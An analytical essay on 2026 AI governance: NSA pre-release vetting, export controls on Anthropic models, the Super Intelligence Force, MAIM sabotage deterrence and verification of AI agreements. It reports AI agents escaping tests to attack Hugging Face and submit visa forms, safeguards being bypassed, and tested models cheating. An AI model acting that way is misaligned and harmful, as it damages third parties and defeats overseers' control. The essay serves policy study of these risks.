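The first big confrontation of 2026 was over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models, and had little to do with secret knowledge of them. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, shortly before the company announced Mythos Preview in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the case was unresolved in early June.

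The label gave the Pentagon leverage because it threatened Anthropic's sales to many companies as well as to the Pentagon. The Pentagon still could not stop Anthropic from releasing models to everyone else, and Anthropic continued to do so.

Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the national security agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". They also had until October to set up a partnership with frontier companies to share threat intelligence and test models together. If both plans work, the agencies will know more about each model and depend less on any one developer, so they could more easily reject a developer's conditions in the next dispute over permitted uses.

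### What the government saw of Mythos

One department was treating Anthropic as a danger to its supply chain, but other parts of the government worked closely with the company despite the dispute. CAISI and the National Nuclear Security Administration both relied on Anthropic's cooperation to test its models.

CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, urgently called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos Preview's apparent ability to find software flaws. Although this was advice, banks have good reason to listen to the officials who oversee them.

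Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, repeated a far more dramatic account he had heard from others, in which Mythos broke into classified systems. The published tests give reason to doubt the strongest reading of this account. AISI, for example, had shown only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. Classified networks are also normally cut off from the internet, so somebody would probably have had to place the model inside or give it a connection. If testers did so with permission, the model may have taken over machines from a starting point no outside attacker would have. That would still be alarming, but it would not show that a criminal with a Mythos account could read state secrets.

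### The order on classified vetting

Plans for a presidential order on testing followed the announcement of Mythos Preview. An early, unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the May version was voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model, though some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

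He signed a revised version without ceremony on 2 June. The official text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is also known as Executive Order 14409. It gave the agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for access. The process has three main steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using the classified benchmark.
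2. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government may together choose the partners who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to other partners. Many news reports described them as a period before public release, which may be much later. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. It was expanding the group to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), and still had not released the model to the public.

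The order also moved influence from civilian testers towards the NSA. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the new process. BGR says the May draft did not give it that role. But the order does not name Commerce among those the NSA director consults when deciding whether a particular model is covered.

The order sets binding deadlines for the agencies but does not bind developers. Its section on testing expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) adds that any regulation would have to come from Congress. However, the disclaimer covers only that section, and the order leaves the agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, untouched. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose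 review lasts more than 30 days can't sue under it to end the review, though it can withdraw and release the model.

Formally, the NSA gets information and, at most, a delay that the developer has accepted. But a company may hesitate to refuse a government that can hurt it in other ways. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculate that resisting would harm them more than complying. She cites a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during the summer, when the framework was still unfinished and nobody had published rules for when a review began or what would justify extending it.

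The administration finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose review results or who had taken part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The review evidently didn't prevent Astra's release, but outsiders don't know whether it changed the model's safeguards or the list of early customers.

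### The directive on foreign nationals

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his government used older laws to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday afternoon, the government told it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, though older Claude models kept working, and said it believed there had been a misunderstanding.

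National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls also covered foreigners inside the country because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version with safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to fewer customers.

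The US apparently imposed the restriction because officials had reportedly found ways to get past Fable's safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic said the concern was a possible way of getting Fable to help with restricted cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. It described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. If these accounts are right, advice about the safeguards triggered the restriction, though no public evidence shows that the finding came from an intelligence agency.

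A ban on foreign users is an odd remedy for faulty safeguards, since an American criminal could exploit the same fault. The government probably chose it because export law was the power it had. The ban addressed the problem only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans and so cut off Americans too, including hospitals and banks. A developer that could check every user's nationality would have kept serving Americans with the same faulty safeguards.

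During the suspension the Commerce Department authorised release to particular trusted partners, according to the title of a law firm's note that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, so officials were choosing customers for a product they did not own. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department lifted the controls without explaining them, and that Anthropic had restored access by 1 July, 19 days after the instruction. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic repaired the safeguards, officials decided that they had overreacted, or the two sides made a bargain. Zafar notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the sequence alone doesn't show that the directive was a punishment.

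The directive worked as a veto for 19 days. It was clumsy and expensive, and a government that used it often would drive foreign customers to Chinese models. The threat of using it may last longer, because every developer now knows that a voluntary review is the milder option.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After more incidents over the summer, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies on 29 September and announced the White House Accord. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face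 embarrassment but no fine. The accord doesn't give the government power to veto a release.

The same day, Trump signed another order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) points out that the order changed the government's vocabulary without creating a technical category. The new name therefore doesn't mean officials think AI has surpassed human abilities.

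Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair, Jay Clayton, oversees all the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, a post he had then held for only two months. He formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and cites financial regulators' risk-management practices as models for AI. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Although an intelligence chief leads the group, it is far from a purely intelligence body. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director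 Jay Clayton* (2026)).

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations. These are therefore due around 12 February 2027. They are to cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on hacking, biological risks and the control of models. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

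Incident reporting is the part of this work most likely to change what agencies know. Michael is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. To argue for it, Clayton has cited a case in which, MeriTalk (2026) reports, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The government could easily miss 20 unfinished forms among the others it receives, but the developer should be able to identify the sender from its logs. A duty to report would give the government some of the information that METR got from OpenAI only by invitation, without the limit of seven questions.

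Companies had no such duty to report by early December. The charter asks whether the law should require reporting, but the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The Force's leaders still warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. Clayton also said of companies whose AI hacks a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Prosecuting such a company would be harder than warning it, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, and a developer whose agent escapes from a test can say it did not intend the hack.

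On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, set up three weeks earlier. It coordinates cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an investigation and before they bring charges, though they may skip this in an emergency. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* says the task force includes the FBI and the National Security Division and wants more routine reporting of AI risks. This gives Clayton's group closer ties to prosecutors, who can take a company to court but can't block a release without legal grounds.

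Two Democrats in Congress doubt that the Force will achieve much. Lori Trahan complained that it has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Trahan's complaint is harder to answer, because another president could undo most of what the Force recommends unless Congress writes it into law.

### Britain and China

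Britain relies on cooperation and publishes more. AISI works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and tests models by agreement with developers, but it can't forbid a release. This gives the British government information and some leverage over developers, who won't want a public warning from AISI on launch day. But the British government has little leverage over the American government, whose June directive took Fable 5 away from British users too.

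In China the state's role in releases is more formal. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration runs this system, which gives it something much closer to a legal veto over domestic launches than the NSA has. It is an internet regulator, not an intelligence service. The intelligence services can seek information separately under a 2017 law that requires organisations to support state intelligence work. It is not publicly known how often they have used this law on AI companies.

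### Whether intelligence agencies should lead

The best reason for giving intelligence agencies the lead is that they have information nobody else does. For example, a foreign hacking unit might break into several water companies but repeatedly fail to take control of the pumps. An agency that had intercepted the unit's messages would know that a model good at that step was more dangerous than its average score suggested, while a civilian tester would see only one more solved task.

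Agencies also have buildings, networks and vetted staff for handling dangerous secrets. Testers want models without their usual safeguards, and tests of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may contain secrets. Classified benchmark questions are also unlikely to end up in a model's training data. De Mooy criticises the American process but accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle.

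The main argument against giving the NSA access is that its job of protecting computers conflicts with its job of breaking into them. During its 30 days with a covered model, the agency could use it to find software flaws and save them for its own operations. The NSA reportedly exploited a Windows flaw for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it in 2017. Hackers then published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and within weeks criminals or spies had used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

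The June order contains two partial safeguards. Government access is subject to "appropriate" limits on use. A Treasury-led clearinghouse, with the NSA as one of its partners, is also supposed to check software flaws and help distribute fixes. But because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the limits forbid the NSA from using a developer's model to collect flaws for its own attacks.

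Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order overall but told CBN that letting one official, the NSA director, decide which models qualify set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use the process against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. The choice of trusted partners is open to the same abuse. Early access could be worth a great deal to a bank or a software company, and Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing among them. By August about 100 organisations had access, according to De Mooy, who calls this an industrial policy without accountability.

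De Mooy models her proposal on the old export rules for encryption. The government published the key lengths above which a product needed a licence, so companies could check their own obligations, while the agencies' assessment methods stayed classified. For AI models, she wants public criteria, written reasons, a right of appeal, and a review that ends in release unless the government invokes a specific legal power. The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a non-profit that she advises, proposes ten similar principles, including keeping security reviews separate from unrelated disputes with a company.

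A model's hacking ability can't be measured as precisely as the length of an encryption key, so a published threshold would be crude, and some developers would train their models to stay just below it. Releasing a model by default when the review deadline passes could also be dangerous if testers had only just found a problem. But an agency that finds a serious danger on the thirtieth day should be able to explain it to another authority, at least in secret.

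The agencies' secrets and facilities are most useful in testing, and the case against involving them is strongest when it comes to making decisions. A sensible division would let the NSA measure models' hacking abilities and report to a civilian body, which would decide under published rules and answer to Congress. The June order does nearly the opposite, since the NSA director decides which models count and the civilian testers advise. This is less serious than it would be under a licensing system, because the director's decision carries no formal power to block a release, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later made the framework compulsory.

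### What outsiders lose when findings are classified

Days after Trump signed the June order, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. But on 23 July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released the model and four days before the deadline it had set for publishing the weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, K3 failed to produce the most serious kind of attack using any of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's browser, while the best closed models did so for about twenty. K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company in one of ten attempts.

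A hospital body could use those numbers to tell members that an attacker would soon be able to download a model capable of taking over a weakly defended network, but that this model was still much worse than the closed models at turning new flaws into attacks. Hospitals would then have reason to close off their networks first. If the governments had classified the assessment, hospitals might have received only general advice to update everything quickly, like the advice in the Five Eyes statement.

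Independent evaluators lose the chance to find mistakes. AISI disclosed the configuration error in its hardest simulation, so readers can discount the result. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark could put the wrong models under review for months. Outside researchers with access to the benchmark might notice the error, but they couldn't warn anyone without permission.

A disarmament charity or a journalist cannot even tell whether a review took place. If the government published the names of the models it had reviewed, how long each review took and whether it led to a restriction, outsiders could at least see whether one company's models always waited longest. De Mooy asks for yearly statistics on these points and prompt notice of any restriction. Publishing this information would not reveal how to attack a hospital or how the NSA tests models for that ability. By September the administration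 had committed to publishing none of this, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had written to the White House asking it to release the framework.

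## Monitoring as a basis for sabotage threats and for agreements

A government has legal power over AI developers in its own country but not over those in a rival state. It can use intelligence about a rival's developers mainly to threaten the rival or to make an agreement with it. A threat works only if the government can notice a dangerous project in time to stop it, and an agreement works only if each side can catch the other cheating.

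### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed the best-known system of threats, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since taken charge of Meta's AI models. They compare their scheme to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because neither would survive. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument has four premises:

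1. A state that alone possessed a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals can see it coming.
3. They can disable the project before it succeeds.
4. Because every state knows this, none makes the attempt.

The first premise is meant to hold whether or not the state can control what it builds. A state that can might invent weapons that make its rivals' nuclear forces ineffective, for example by finding their submarines, while one that can't puts everyone in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They point out that even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

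They base the third premise on the vulnerability of data centres. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which is evidence that frightened governments plan such attacks. But the United States never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so a state that wanted a superintelligence might reasonably hope that its rivals would hesitate too.

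Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a rival's possible responses as a ladder, with spying at the bottom. The next step is covert sabotage, which makes training go wrong or equipment fail without an obvious culprit. After that come open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, then physical attacks on these sites, and finally attacks or threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state that objects to a project can start low and give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their ladders to one another in advance, so that no government mistakes a sabotaged training run for the start of a war.

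They would also put AI data centres far from cities. States would agree not to fortify them, because a state that could protect its data centres could ignore its rivals' threats. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

### Whether rivals can see it coming

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives four reasons to doubt that states can monitor each other well enough for MAIM to work. One is that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress, as DeepSeek's unexpected progress showed. Hardware can indicate the size of a project, but MAIM requires a government to know how close its rival is to superintelligence, which is much harder to infer.

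AI could also advance too quickly for sabotage to work. In a "fast takeoff", AI would reach superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Nobody has observed such a process, so estimates of its speed are guesses, but saboteurs who need weeks to prepare would be too late to stop one that took days.

Dispersed development also means more laboratories to watch. Arnold thinks Chinese spies have the easier task because American laboratories guard their secrets poorly and Chinese counterintelligence operates under fewer legal limits. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which helps American analysts, but a released model reveals little about the next one. This imbalance is itself dangerous because the side that knows less about its rival has more reason to assume the worst.

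Spying to find out how far a rival has got is hard to distinguish from spying to catch up, because both can involve copying the same research records. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by placing the theft of model weights a step above ordinary espionage on their ladder. But a company that finds an intruder in its network may not know what the intruder came for. Its government may treat monitoring as theft, or as preparation for sabotage, and tighten security, which makes later monitoring less effective. Arnold adds that a state fearing sabotage would have good reason to spread false reports that it was behind.

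### Red lines and credible threats

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the scheme with the requirements of deterrence theory. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. According to the paper, a state that wants to deter a rival must draw a line that the rival can't avoid crossing, announce it clearly and be able to detect a crossing. It must also be visibly able and willing to carry out a threat that outweighs what the rival hopes to gain. The rival must also weigh what it stands to gain and lose.

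Hendrycks has suggested one possible line, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is very late, since little time may remain to respond. It may also be impossible to tell when a laboratory has crossed the line. Suppose AI systems do 60 per cent of a laboratory's research in spring, 70 per cent in summer and 80 per cent in autumn. No single step is large enough to justify an attack. A government could instead forbid models that can automate research, but a model trained to program well is likely to acquire some of that ability, and developers can add to a model's abilities after training.

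Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In war games about superintelligence, players representing America and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing, though MIRI admits the sample is small. The prospect of delay may not deter a state that believes world domination is at stake. The threatening state would then have to threaten punishment as well, such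 as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the risk of a wider war.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the research institute RAND, raises a simpler problem with such threats. A state loses its AI programme whether it obeys and gives the programme up or defies the threat and is sabotaged. If defiance leaves the state no worse off, it might as well continue the programme.

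*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes this argument and replies that a state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. It could have added that if the threat covers only automated AI research, a state that obeys keeps the rest of its AI industry, whereas a state whose data centres are attacked may lose much of that too. Obeying and being attacked would then no longer be equally damaging. But this reply works only if rivals can tell automated research from ordinary use of the same data centre, so it depends on the visibility that Arnold doubts.

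Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague red lines can be an asset. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because a state may not know when a rival's secret research has crossed its red line. A power grid failure is obvious to everyone, so a cyberattacker is uncertain only about the American response.

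Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would endanger peace with or without MAIM. They are probably right about where the fear comes from. However, a government that has already prepared its sabotage can act on a false alarm much faster than one that hasn't.

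### When an attack on weak evidence looks rational

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a government sees signs of a project that would let a rival dominate it if the project is real. Domination would be a loss of 1,000. An attack would lead to retaliation with a loss of 50, whether or not the project is real, and would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping a real one. The table shows the government's losses if it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the project is real.

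| Choice | Loss if the project is real | Loss if it isn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Attack | 550 | 50 | 150 |

Attacking looks better, although the government thinks it four times as likely as not that the project doesn't exist. In general, attacking has the lower expected loss when

*p* > *K* / (*sD*)

where *p* is the probability that the project is real, *K* is the cost of retaliation, *s* is the chance that an attack stops a real project and *D* is the loss from domination. Here the threshold is 50 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 10 per cent. An alarm that was right only 30 per cent of the time, like the one in the earlier detection example, would easily exceed it. A government that attacked on every such alarm would hit an innocent target seven times out of ten.

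The result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Attack looks better when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Domination costs 200 instead of 1,000 | 50% |
| An attack works 10% of the time instead of 50% | 50% |
| Retaliation costs 500 instead of 50 | Never |

Much of the argument over MAIM is about these quantities. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, *D* is smaller. They give payoffs for such a race but use them only to rank the outcomes. A ranking can't settle whether to wait or attack, because that depends on how much worse domination would be than war. MIRI's doubts about sabotage imply a small *s*, and a rival with nuclear weapons could make *K* enormous.

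RAND researchers have also proposed alternatives to threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. If resilience makes an attack achieve less, it lowers *s* and gives a nervous rival less reason to attack. Under MAIM, by contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues want the largest data centres to stay vulnerable, which preserves one of the conditions that make an early attack attractive.

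The government could also wait a month for better evidence. Suppose the evidence will settle the question, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a real project will by then be impossible to stop. The expected loss is

0.2 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 550) = 119,

which is better than attacking at once. An immediate attack looks better only if the chance of being too late is above about 44 per cent. Belief in a very fast breakthrough can therefore tip the decision, even though nobody knows how fast one would be. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion takes months or years, the government should nearly always keep looking. Real evidence rarely settles anything in a month, however, which makes waiting less attractive than it is here.

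The example also leaves out the rival's reactions. Arnold describes how each side might strike first because it expects the other to. A rival that knows it faces attack once suspicion reaches 10 per cent will probably hide even its harmless projects, and hiding them will look suspicious.

### Checking an agreement

If two states agreed to limit the size of training runs and ban certain kinds of AI research, each would want to verify that the other was complying. *Superintelligence Strategy* also favours verification, as a way to make the standoff safer, but two papers by MIRI researchers cover it in more detail. MIRI supports a halt, so it has a reason to hope that verification is possible, though both papers describe the gaps openly.

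*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that inspectors start by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might report their own location, calculated from how long signals take to reach them from several known places, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

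The inspectors would then have to account for how the operator uses the chips. For example, the agreement might ban training runs of 24 million chip-hours or more. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the inspectors can confirm what the operator did with 95 per cent of them, 12 million remain unexplained, too few for a banned run. But ten such centres would have 120 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for five banned runs if the operator could split the training across sites. Inspectors could check the operator's records by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but arranging such computers would be difficult.

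Research is harder to police than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible measures and cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No inspector could find every cluster that small. However, a method that works on eight chips is of limited use until somebody trains a large model with it. Scher therefore suggests reviewing the training code on the largest clusters, which would be under inspection, for unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't catch the secret research, but would make it harder to exploit.

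Human sources can reveal activity that counting chips would miss. Scher considers whistleblowers and national intelligence the most effective means of finding covert projects. He cites the American financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he suggests governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a facility's staff.

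These sources would work best together. An engineer might report a hidden laboratory, and an intelligence service might find that the company behind it has rented many chips. Neither fact proves a violation, but together they could justify an inspection, where inspectors could look at the machines and question employees separately. Since the 1970s, arms-control treaties have allowed states to use their own intelligence for verification and forbidden interference with it. Spying would thus continue under an agreement, but for a purpose both sides had accepted.

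Monitors can learn more about a data centre when they have consent to inspect it. An analyst who sees in satellite images that one has doubled its cooling can only guess why. An inspector can ask for the records, compare them with the machines and question a technician who doesn't know what the manager has said. A refusal is also more suspicious when a state has promised access, because without an agreement almost every developer would turn a foreign inspector away.

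But a cheating state would consent to inspections only at sites it had declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by letting its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the host can't refuse. No state has ever demanded one. Perhaps none has needed to, but states may also keep their suspicions private because accusing another government carries too much political risk. An AI agreement would need both a legal right to such inspections and a procedure that governments were willing to use.

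Inspectors could also take secrets back to their own governments. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system examine the code and report only whether the site complies. Both governments would have to trust that system, which would be difficult because every frontier model that AISI tested for cheating had cheated.

Automation may also weaken verification that relies on people. Scher notes that most AI research still needs both chips and human experts, but would need only chips once AI systems could do it alone. A project without human researchers has few people who could be interviewed or who might report it. States that want an agreement therefore have some reason to reach one early.

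### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed on far less than this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese statement announced the same measures but used the term AI instead of superintelligence. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", while Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Neither statement limits what anyone may build, so there are no agreed limits to verify yet.

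According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes his hopes for the next meeting, planned for Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, where he expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. On the eve of that summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

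Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects an alert if an AI agent breaks into websites in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

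By early December, the American side had not met Triolo's first condition, because companies still had no general duty to report. Even with such a duty, a government can't pass on what a company doesn't know. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese laboratory, the US government might have had nothing to send through the channel that week, while Chinese analysts wondered whether the United States had begun to escalate as MAIM describes.

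An honest alert could help a great deal in such a crisis. In the decision example, a message that lowered China's suspicion from 20 to 8 per cent would make waiting the better choice. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so China would want an independent way to check it.

### Non-state organisations between rival states

An outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs might provide that check by confirming that the agents had been taking a test and that nobody had told them to attack. The evaluator has no army, so its presence in a laboratory is less alarming than a foreign intelligence officer's. It can also publish evidence that a government would prefer to classify.

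Either side might distrust the evaluator. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI agreed. Chinese officials could fairly ask what an American organisation would do if its host or its government wanted a different answer. American officials would similarly distrust a Chinese institute, because Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Both governments would more readily accept a joint team or an institute from a third country, especially if it gave them the same raw records. The team would have to be formed before the crisis, because two suspicious governments are unlikely to agree on its members during one.

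Private organisations can also help governments talk to each other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Their employer, the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, runs CATALINK, a project for a resilient global communications system intended to prevent conflicts or keep them from escalating. A non-profit can design and test such a system without asking either government to trust the other's equipment, but it can't make either country's president respond to a message.

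Non-state organisations can also raise suspicion without good reason. In the decision example, a private report that moved a government's estimate from 8 to 12 per cent would make an attack look rational. Strider and SCSP's total for Chinese data centres could cause a rise of that size if read carelessly, because it includes capacity that is only planned. A firm that sells warnings loses little when one turns out to be exaggerated, but governments that act on it could end up at war. These organisations could remove some of this risk at almost no cost by publishing error margins and stating which sites are only planned.

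An evaluator trusted by both sides would attract spies, because one recruited employee could reveal the plans of developers in two countries. The evaluator could limit the damage by keeping staff who work in one country away from the other's records, but then fewer of its people could make the comparisons that provide much of its value. Deliberate leaks are harder to judge. An engineer who reveals a secret project to an inspector is a whistleblower under the agreement, but the engineer's own government may see a spy. If the engineer gives documents about the project to a newspaper instead, the public learns of the violation, but armed groups and other states may learn the banned method.

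Deterrence between states does little to restrain a non-state saboteur. MAIM relies on each state having an AI project to lose, and a criminal gang or violent movement has none. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whoever is behind it. This is true of the deterrent effect, but if such a group damaged an American data centre during a period of tension with China, the US government would need to know who was responsible when deciding whether to retaliate. A group that wanted a war between the two countries might even leave clues pointing to China.

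Hendrycks and colleagues would keep chips, weights and dangerous AI abilities away from such groups. However, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual threats work only if a laboratory's security is strong enough to stop non-state groups from stealing its weights but weak enough for rival states to see what it is doing. Security of that strength is roughly the third level on RAND's scale, where the leading American laboratories probably are now.

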